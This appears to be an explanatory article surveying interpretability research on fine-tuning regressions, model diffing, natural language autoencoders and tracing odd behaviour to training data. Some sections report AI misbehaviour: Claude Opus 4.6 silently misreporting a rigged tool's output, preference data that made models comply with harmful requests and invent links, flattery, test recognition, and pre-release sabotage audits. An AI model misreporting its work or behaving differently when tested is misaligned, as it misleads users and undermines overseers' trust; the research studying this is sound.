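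Looping does not always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits *Hopping Too Late* and another 2024 study with diagnosing the problem, and describes looping as the natural fix. Its basic looped model scored 71.1% on new questions about familiar entities, but 8.3% on questions about entities it had seen only in single facts. The amount of practice may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Zhang and colleagues, who used about seven two-hop examples for each practised fact, while Fu and colleagues used two. *Latent Fact Composition* reports that looped models failed on unpractised facts when training included only two or four such examples per fact.

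Fu and colleagues examined the activations to find the remaining problem. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 100%, but the activation's cosine similarity to that entity's embedding was only about 0.3. The second pass therefore received an input unlike the clean embeddings that the layers had learned to process. Mixing the activation roughly equally with the embedding of its most probable token raised both scores to nearly 100% without further training.

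The resulting design, DiscoLoop, adds an embedding of the model's current best guesses to the activations between passes. This gives the next pass some of the benefit of a written name without producing any text. DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy on artificial multi-hop tasks. In trials of ordinary language-model training, it also predicted text better and scored higher on standard benchmarks than other looped designs.

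## What fine-tuning breaks, found by comparing two versions of a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of data. It can damage skills unrelated to the new data, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *HyperRepair*. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to sort voice commands into seven types, its accuracy fell from 39.3% to 0% on a mathematics test and from 56.1% to 1.8% on a programming test.

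Both tests require the model to write out a solution. On 12 other tests, where the model only has to score a set of possible answers, its average fell much less, from 65.8% to 57.6%. The model may have learned to reply with a short label while keeping most of its knowledge.

A developer in this position needs to know whether fine-tuning has erased a skill or only suppressed it. A small correction may restore a suppressed skill, but the model has to relearn an erased one. One way to find out is model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model to see what training changed. The name comes from software, where programmers review the differences ("diffs") between versions instead of rereading the whole program.

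### Relearning and rewording

The simplest way to test whether a fine-tuned model still has a skill is to teach it the skill again. If it does, it should learn faster than a similar model that never had the skill. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tried this on small models that write simple stories. The models first learned to include plot twists and were then fine-tuned not to. One fine-tuned version wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never trained on any. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model included them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%.

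Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. But all six fine-tuned versions were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 steps.

A second experiment shows how fine-tuning can hide a skill. Jain and colleagues trained a small model mostly to count the letter "a" in strings, then fine-tuned it to count "b". The fine-tuning strings always had one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the new answer by counting the a's and adding one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the original skill and made the new one worse, and a probe could still read the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an old skill a "wrapper". However, their data made the shortcut unusually easy, and higher learning rates sometimes damaged the old skill.

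Rewording the prompt can also reveal a suppressed skill. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan in which a different prompt restored lost capabilities.

### Suppression comes first, erasure later

What fine-tuning breaks can depend on how long it lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their own output, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps.

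Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how the weights move. While the model is learning to avoid the old rules, successive updates push in the same direction. Later updates are mostly random noise, which moves the weights much more slowly. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the distance moved after t steps is roughly:

consistent updates: η × t

random updates: η × √t

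The time needed to cover a fixed distance is proportional to 1/η when the model stops using a skill and to 1/η² when it loses the skill, where η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time until the model stops using a skill and quadruple the time until it loses it. Experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions. Penalising movement away from the original weights could preserve the old rules, while strong weight decay made the model lose them sooner.

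The pattern also appeared in an eight-layer model trained on English and French. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped producing French well before step 100. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before about step 100, but after that it relearned the language much less easily. The evidence for larger models is thin. When the researchers fine-tuned the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on code formatting, the pattern appeared only in some cases.

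### A shift that hides old facts

Palit and colleagues found that forgetting during fine-tuning can partly reverse itself. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on documents about invented people and tracked facts the model already knew. Recall of these old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall then partly recovered, even though the old facts never reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly.

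The proposed explanation is that the new documents have a similar form and draw their answers from a limited set. Early in training, this shifts the model's activations in a common direction that favours the new answers. The old facts are still distinct from one another, but the new answers score higher than the old ones. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift gets in the way and training reverses it.

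With a second set of documents, about real products and their manufacturers, the model never recovered the old facts. A product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shift may have remained useful.

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, they split the change into simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest, and subtracted the largest:

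change in W = part 1 + part 2 + part 3 + …

repaired W = W after fine-tuning − part 1

This restored most of the lost recall for both kinds of document, while subtracting a random change of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some of the new facts, but at the same accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old ones than the unedited model. This is good evidence that much of the forgetting was suppression, although it comes from a single one-billion-parameter model.

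### Patching from one version into the other

Activation patching can show where two versions of a model differ. Researchers give both versions the same prompt and copy an activation from one into the same place in the other. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues used this method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to study how models answer prompts that list objects in boxes and then ask what one box contains. Llama 7B answered 66% correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82% correctly.

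Prakash and colleagues identified 72 attention heads that perform the task in Llama. Those heads alone reproduced 88 to 89% of the fine-tuned versions' accuracy, so fine-tuning had mainly strengthened an existing mechanism. The researchers also took the output of the heads that fetch the object's name in a fine-tuned version and copied it into Llama, which then did as well as the fine-tuned version. This may only have given Llama the finished answer. Copying the output of earlier heads, which carry the object's position, is a better test and also produced a substantial gain.

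Researchers could use the same procedure to locate a lost skill by copying activations from the older version into the newer one. Prakash and colleagues used it only to explain a skill that had improved.

### Crosscoders: one dictionary for two models

Patching requires a known failure to trace. A crosscoder can search for differences without one. Lindsey and colleagues (2024), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, introduced it as a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features for two models. When both models read the same text, each feature j has one strength, fⱼ, but a separate vector for each model. Leaving out a constant term:

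old model's activation ≈ sum of fⱼ × (old vector of feature j)

new model's activation ≈ sum of fⱼ × (new vector of feature j)

If only one model uses a feature, its vector for the other model should shrink to nothing. The relative decoder norm measures this:

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (new length − old length) ÷ the larger of the two lengths)

| Old length | New length | Relative norm | Interpretation |
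|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Only in the old model |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | Stronger in the new model |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Only in the new model |

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of one million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model. Some were easy to interpret, but most were not.

### Features that only look new

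Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many apparently new features also exist in the old model. The cause is the penalty that keeps few features active, which for each feature is:

penalty = fⱼ × (old length + new length)

This creates two kinds of error. If a feature is weaker in the old model, the penalty can push its old vector to zero even though the old model still uses the feature. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and its vectors have length 2 in both models. The penalty is 2 + 2 = 4 whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or two separate ones, so it doesn't favor the shared feature.

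Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. For each apparently new feature, they find the multiple of its new vector that best fits the old model's activations, then do the same for the new model:

ratio = best multiple for the old model ÷ best multiple for the new model

A ratio near 0 means the feature really is new, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Computing the ratio separately for the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses shows which of the two errors occurred. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently new features failed the check.

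BatchTopK corrects this by dropping the penalty on length and keeping only the strongest features across each batch of text. Most of the features it marked as new passed the check, and they also affected the output. Minder and colleagues added the half of these features with the highest relative norms to the base model's activations, then ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. This shrank the gap between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's by 50% over the first few tokens of a reply. Adding the other half shrank it by only 6%.

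Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found another distortion. Features specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Experiments with artificial data suggest that this happens when the crosscoder has too few features. A shared feature helps to reconstruct both models, so a feature that helps with only one has to cover more concepts to be as useful. Reserving some features for shared information made the rest easier to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites such results as evidence that apparent differences between models can come partly from how the crosscoder was trained.

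Even a corrected crosscoder could miss a capability regression. If fine-tuning suppresses a skill without erasing it, the skill's features may remain intact in both models, and the crosscoder would then classify them as shared. The features of an erased skill should be among those found only in the old model, but Minder and colleagues left that group largely unexplored.

### Subtracting activations and scores

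A much simpler comparison can reveal the subject of a narrow fine-tune. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs both versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts, subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at a middle layer, and averages the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions. It then uses Patchscopes to translate the averages into tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with cooking.

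An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the two models. The traces mostly disappeared when the training data also included ordinary text.

Removing the average difference from the fine-tuned model made it worse on its fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. This fits Palit and colleagues' finding that a shift common to all inputs can suppress knowledge the model had before fine-tuning.

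*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' output scores. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then finds the tokens listed most often. It identified more relevant tokens than the activation differences did, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. Because the method counts only scores that rose, it is better suited to finding what a model has learned than what it has lost.

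### Has a comparison led to a repair?

*HyperRepair* comes closest to using a comparison of activations to restore lost skills. It averages the difference between the two versions' activations over 150 general prompts. A network trained on repairs for nine other fine-tuned models converts this "fingerprint" into a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, which corrects the last layer's activations:

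repaired activation = fine-tuned activation + gate × correction

The gate is close to 1 for general prompts and close to 0 for prompts from the new task. In the voice-command model, the repair raised accuracy from 0% to 35.8% on the mathematics test and from 1.8% to 36.0% on the programming test. A network this small probably didn't learn that much mathematics, so the skill had likely survived fine-tuning.

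The comparison contributed only part of the gain. On the three Qwen models held out for testing, repair raised the average score across 15 tests from about 54.0% to 61.2%, compared with 63.3% for the original model. A single repair applied to all three without fingerprints scored only 2.24 points lower. The side networks were also trained on labelled examples of general tasks, which taught them more than the models had lost. One repaired model averaged 66.7%, above the original. The repair is a research method, and its fingerprints do not identify which part of a model failed.

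None of these studies reports that a developer compared two versions' internals, found a lost capability and corrected it in a released model. A company could have done so without publishing it. Most published comparisons concern behaviour and safety. Barez and colleagues present model diffing as a way to find problems such as flattery and reward hacking (earning a high training score without doing the intended task). *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning and tested them on ten models with planted false facts, harmful tendencies, hidden preferences or a secret word. The method did about as well as ones that don't use a learned dictionary.

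Developers can also reduce forgetting without diagnosing what fine-tuning broke. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data greatly reduces forgetting, even at a high learning rate. Developers who no longer have the pretraining data can use similar text generated by the model.

### Cost and yield compared with ordinary tests

Training a crosscoder takes more compute than running a wide set of tests on both versions. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used 400 million tokens to train a crosscoder with 16,384 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. A test set of 20,000 questions, at about 500 tokens each, would use 10 million tokens per model. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in tokens, because writing an answer takes more compute per token than reading a text. Activation differences take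 far less compute, since they use only 50,000 token positions.

Tests also give a more direct result than crosscoders. The tests in *HyperRepair* showed which skills had declined and by how much. With a crosscoder, someone still has to interpret the features and check whether they affect the output.

The main argument for comparing two models' internals is that tests detect only the losses someone thought to test for. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) used crosscoders to detect side effects of fine-tuning without data from the task. But the method is limited for rare skills, because general text contains few examples of them, and these skills are also the most likely to lack ready-made tests. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed grammatical features across pretraining checkpoints and argued that benchmarks don't show how such abilities develop. Diff Mining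 found words related to about a third of the hidden biases planted in a set of test models, without searching for any particular bias.

Once a test has found a regression, a developer can reword the prompt or briefly retrain the model on old examples to check whether the skill survives. Neither method requires access to activations. If the skill does survive, comparing the two versions' weights or activations may show what is suppressing it. Developers can also look for the cause in individual training examples, as the next section describes.

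## Tracing odd behaviour to faulty training data

A chatbot can behave oddly because some of its training examples taught it to. Developers usually fine-tune a chatbot in at least two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The preference-training studies below use a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Either kind of dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of examples, too many to read, so it is hard to find the ones that cause a particular behaviour.

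Some of the behaviours in this section are bad habits or weakened safeguards rather than capability failures, but researchers look for their causes in the same way.

### Russian answers to English prompts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its testing before release, gives an example. A user writes in English about sitting awake at 3 a.m. drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room, and the model replies in Russian. The model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the vodka to champagne, so the mention of vodka wasn't needed to trigger the switch.

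To find out when the model began to treat the user as Russian, the researchers used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short English description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt, much as in Patchscopes, and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. For an activation h and a description z, training minimises the average of:

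loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two vectors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training to predict h from z. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller loss. The researchers measure progress as:

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ loss from always guessing the average activation

A description can achieve a low loss without being true or even readable. The verbalizer writes nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most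 of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code, which the two models could in principle develop.

### From descriptions to malformed pairs

In the vodka example, the descriptions mentioned Russian starting at the word "next" in "the next room", several words before the vodka. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". At "sitting", the description suggested broken English, "likely translated from Russian". The researchers then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to long before it switched, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

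This led the researchers to suspect that some prompts in the SFT data had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language. A model can predict the language of such a response only by finding traces of the original language in the translated prompt. That would explain why Claude attended so closely to faint cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report later finding training data that matched this description.

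They do not report retraining the model without the malformed pairs, so their evidence that the pairs caused the switching is that the fault they found matched the one they predicted. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes further and calls the pairs the cause. None of these accounts reports that Anthropic removed the pairs or fixed the problem another way. The system card attributes the switching to "earlier versions" of Opus 4.6, which suggests that it had stopped or become rarer by release, but the card does not explain why.

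It is also unclear how much the NLA contributed. A Russian answer to an English prompt is already a reason to look for training pairs that mix languages, and a simple language-identification program could flag them. The program would also flag legitimate examples, such as translation requests, whereas the descriptions gave the researchers a more specific pattern to look for.

The researchers also used the NLA on a failure they call "answer thrashing". Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the answer to a maths problem was 24, but kept writing 48. The NLA helped the researchers investigate their existing suspicion that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers in the training data.

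### False details in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a rhyme about a man and a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another description, of a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about specific details. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. They therefore look for repeated themes, as they did when they counted mentions of each language across whole conversations.

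Anyone can check a statement about the text by reading the text, but a statement about the model's reasoning is harder to check and may be just as unreliable.

Longer training does not solve the problem, since the rate of false statements in Anthropic's models stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training method to slow the growth of false statements in NLAs for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. Their reconstructor predicts a range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single best guess.

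In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried a more direct remedy on Qwen3 8B. For the last 50 training steps, a second language model rewarded true statements in the descriptions and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

In one of their tests, which resembles debugging, Qwen answers a multiple-choice question incorrectly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge must decide from the NLA's description whether the hint caused the error. Scores improved early in training, but neither more training nor a better NLA raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite a study in which several activation-based tools, including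 NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. NLAs may therefore be more useful for finding possible causes than for confirming them.

### The tool returned 492, but Claude reported 491

Anthropic's researchers combined several tools to study another failure, in which Opus 4.6 misreported the output of software it had called. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so a user who relied on the report would not learn that the tool was broken.

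SAE features related to deception were active in the response, so the researchers checked whether the model was deliberately lying. They used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature influences later features and the output. The graph showed an "ends in 92" feature coming from the tool's result and an "ends in 91" feature coming from the user's question, where the model had already worked out the sum before it called the tool. The "ends in 91" feature had more influence on the answer.

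The NLA's descriptions fit this account. They mentioned deception at the misreported answer but not before it, which suggests that the model represented the mismatch only as it wrote the number. The researchers conclude that Claude did not plan to deceive the user. However, an attribution graph gives only estimates. A direct test would suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether the model then reports 492. Anthropic's accounts don't describe such a test or a repair.

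### Ranking preference pairs with a probe

Researchers can search for malformed pairs more easily when they know what the pairs look like. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tried to find the responsible examples from the behaviour alone. They studied OLMo 2 7B because Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) has published its training data and the versions from before and after preference training with DPO. This training had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Both versions refused the same requests without the instruction.

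Xiao and Aranguri represented the change in behaviour and each training pair as vectors, using activations from the version before DPO:

behaviour vector = average of (activation for the new reply − activation for the old reply)

pair vector = activation for the preferred answer − activation for the rejected answer

They averaged the behaviour vector over 150 prompts and call the result a probe. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated the preference training each time:

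| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower scores in mathematics or instruction following, while swapping the labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Dropping four models was the coarsest change and produced the largest reduction, although the probe had identified which four to drop.

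With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe did better than both a gradient-based method and a language model that rated how toxic each answer was, but it did worse than both with the smallest number of pairs removed. The probe's main advantage was cost. Once built, it ranked the whole dataset for about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model.

### Predicting what preference training will teach

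A probe of this kind requires a known behaviour, and the model has to have gone through preference training already. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for problems before training. They used Dolci, Ai2's newer preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs, and an SAE that they had trained on activations from a version of Llama 3.1 8B before DPO. For each pair, they scored every SAE feature:

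score = (1 if the feature is active in the preferred answer, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is active in the rejected answer, otherwise 0)

The method groups related features into clusters and averages their scores. A positive average predicts that DPO will make the model express the cluster's concept more often. To find the responsible data, the method compares a cluster's average within a group of similar pairs with its average in the rest of the dataset. A second version starts from a type of prompt, such as questions about physics, and looks for concepts that the preferred answers express more than the rejected answers do.

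The researchers then trained the model and measured how much each cluster had changed in the model's answers. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). For predictions about particular types of prompt, R² was 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected the lower figure because many of these groups contain only about 0.1% of the data and may have little effect on the model.

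The 0.9 figure is impressive, but it measures changes in SAE features rather than in behaviour that users see. The researchers also used the same SAE to make and check the predictions, on prompts from the training dataset. The features that changed across the whole dataset included formatting and stock refusals, which ordinary text analysis might also have predicted. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the paper, argues that a language model reading the data has to guess what another model will learn from it. Comparing the SAE method with a language model on the same predictions would test that argument.

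In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used activation differences in the preference data to predict how DPO would change the values Olmo 3 7B expresses. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, but the researchers conclude that their method was probably detecting little more than a general decline in refusals.

### What Goodfire could and could not repair

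Dolci was predicted to weaken the models' safeguards. In some of its preference pairs, a user presents a harmful request as fiction, and the preferred answer fulfils the request while the rejected answer is a refusal. After DPO, models from the Llama and Olmo families complied with more harmful requests, although their general abilities had improved.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs, including filtering the data and steering the model during training. The most consistent was reward shaping, which changes what training rewards:

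adjusted reward = original reward − λ × concept score

The concept score measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Reversing the sign rewards a wanted concept, such as refusing harmful requests. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping generally increased refusals of harmful requests, kept refusals of harmless ones low, and preserved much of the gain in general ability. The method that worked best changed the reward and left the data unchanged, although Goodfire's summary describes the result as training on a "debugged dataset".

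The result most relevant to capability failures is that DPO led the model to include many more links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links the researchers inspected were fake. The best repair reduced the number of links, but not to the level before DPO. The researchers also tried to correct three other behaviours tied to particular prompts: flattering users who asked nonsensical physics questions, writing a strange genre of fan fiction, and recognising which benchmark a question came from. The repairs reduced these behaviours on average, but no reduction was statistically significant.

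Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such behaviours are hard to isolate because they combine several concepts. Flattering a user about physics, for example, overlaps with flattery in general, which the model had learned before DPO. Even after the researchers filtered out the relevant preference pairs, DPO made the model somewhat more willing to write the fan fiction. This behaviour also had a source in the SFT data, where they found a much larger group of similar examples.

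To test the repairs on a behaviour with a known cause, the researchers rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in the SFT data to mention goblins, and added preference pairs that favoured answers with goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. All four types of repair greatly reduced the mentions. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and built their goblin detector from separate examples written for the purpose. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the repairs work than that the method can discover an unknown fault.

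These repairs were made as research. Ai2 (2026) published an account of Goodfire's work but does not report changing Dolci or a released Olmo model as a result. It says the work was possible because the data and intermediate models were public. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for developing models.

### When removing the flagged examples changes nothing

Rosser and Lee (2026) found that this approach often fails on SFT data. They trained a pre-SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and picked seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. To find the examples responsible for each behaviour, they used probes, other comparisons of activations, a gradient-based method, and a language model that read and scored each example. They retrained the model without the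 highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

Removing the flagged examples clearly worked better than random removal for refusal, but not for most other behaviours. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such phrases less. The researchers also deleted every double asterisk, the code for bold, from the training examples, but the model used bold in as many answers as before.

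The methods did work when Rosser and Lee knew which data was responsible. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
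|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Gradient-based method | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model reading the data | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used no activations and still did better than the probe. Xiao and Aranguri found the opposite, but on a different task. Risky financial advice is easy to tell from ordinary conversation by reading it. Xiao and Aranguri also asked their language model only about toxicity, while Rosser and Lee gave theirs a detailed scoring guide. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, too, the probe was much cheaper.

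Rosser and Lee's main explanation for the failures is that the model had already learned most of these behaviours before SFT, as part of a general picture of how an assistant talks. Almost any SFT data would then bring them out. Training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems produced most of the behaviours, but not refusal, which supports this explanation. The whole dataset may also teach each behaviour a little, so that removing a quarter of it makes little difference.

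Their training setup limits how far these results apply. To save computing power, they trained with LoRA instead of updating all the weights, and used only a 1% sample of the SFT dataset. The resulting model gave a usable answer, by their measure, in 49% of cases, compared with 98% for Ai2's published model. They also told the language model to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference to the user. This may have made it less effective on some behaviours, such as the use of bold text, which has little to do with those signs.

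The results are compatible with Goodfire's. Both groups found that changing the data can alter how often a model refuses. Their results on formatting differ, as Bhalla and colleagues brought bold text and similar habits close to their earlier levels by filtering preference data. But they only had to prevent an increase during DPO, whereas Rosser and Lee were trying to remove habits that the model may have had before they began training it.

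### How OpenAI traced its goblins

Goodfire chose goblins for its test because of a real incident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

The first clue was that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned such creatures with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to the later use of the model's own answers as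 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, which reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI's investigators could count a distinctive word in the model's answers, rewards and training data, so they had little need for probes, SAEs or any other analysis of activations, and OpenAI does not describe using any. A habit with no fixed wording, such as flattering people about physics, would be much harder to find by searching text.

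OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words from the training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention goblins. OpenAI's account, from April 2026, gives no figures for a model trained after the fixes.

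## Interpretability tools in everyday model development

OpenAI counted words to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. Anthropic's researchers investigated why Claude switched into Russian by reading descriptions of its activations. OpenAI's approach appears to be more typical, as engineers usually begin with tests, transcripts and training data. The best-documented regular uses of interpretability are audits before a model's release and monitors that run while people use the model. Both are mostly used to find unsafe behaviour rather than capability failures.

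### What engineers check first

*Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, presents a prototype toolkit that combines ordinary test scores with interpretability methods such as token attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Beekman studied eight practitioners as they thought aloud while using the toolkit on tasks that involved summarising and simplifying text.

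All eight participants began with a baseline evaluation. They then compared samples, scores and interpretability results rather than relying on any one of them. Three obstacles limited their progress: too little guidance on interpreting and acting on a method's output, a toolkit that made it hard to refine and rerun experiments, and unexplained platform limits that interrupted their work. In a questionnaire, they rated the toolkit good overall but below average for clarity and ease of learning.

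Eight people are too few to represent the profession, and Beekman chose both the tasks and the tool. The thesis shows how practitioners approach interpretability when they are given a tool, but not how many use it at work.

There are good reasons to start with the ordinary methods. They measure the failure directly, and several of them work on models whose weights the engineer cannot see. A company that reaches a model only through an online service usually receives text and perhaps some token probabilities, so it can't train a probe or patch an activation. For a developer with full access, the cases in earlier sections suggest this division of labour:

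| Question | Ordinary check | What activations might add |
|---|---|---|
| Which skills got worse? | Run the same tests on both versions | Point to losses that nobody thought to test |
| What did the model do? | Read transcripts | Show considerations the model did not write down |
| Did the training data teach it? | Search the data for a word or pattern | Rank examples when there is no wording to search for |
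| Does a change fix it? | Retrain and test again | Predict some effects before a full training run |

Transcripts remain important even in specialised safety audits. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest of research papers, describes audits that try to catch sabotage by a model before its release. The audits caught overt saboteurs, but people had to read transcripts because automated agents alone missed the subtler cases. A later digest in the series, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, reports more accurate measurements of misbehaviour from replaying real users' conversations and simulating deployments, neither of which requires activations.

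### Audits and investigations at Anthropic

Anthropic has the best-documented record of using interpretability on models it releases. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 included the investigations of language switching, answer thrashing and misreported tool output described in the previous section. According to the May and June digest, natural language autoencoders also showed that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so in its output. This could make the other results less reliable, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users.

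The company has since moved further towards this kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the team had previously concentrated on the long-term goal of fully understanding a model's mechanisms by splitting it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. Over the previous year, the team had turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies what models are thinking at other levels of detail, without accounting for every part.

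Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of a model's thinking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If more of the work happens internally, someone who reads only the transcript will miss more of it.

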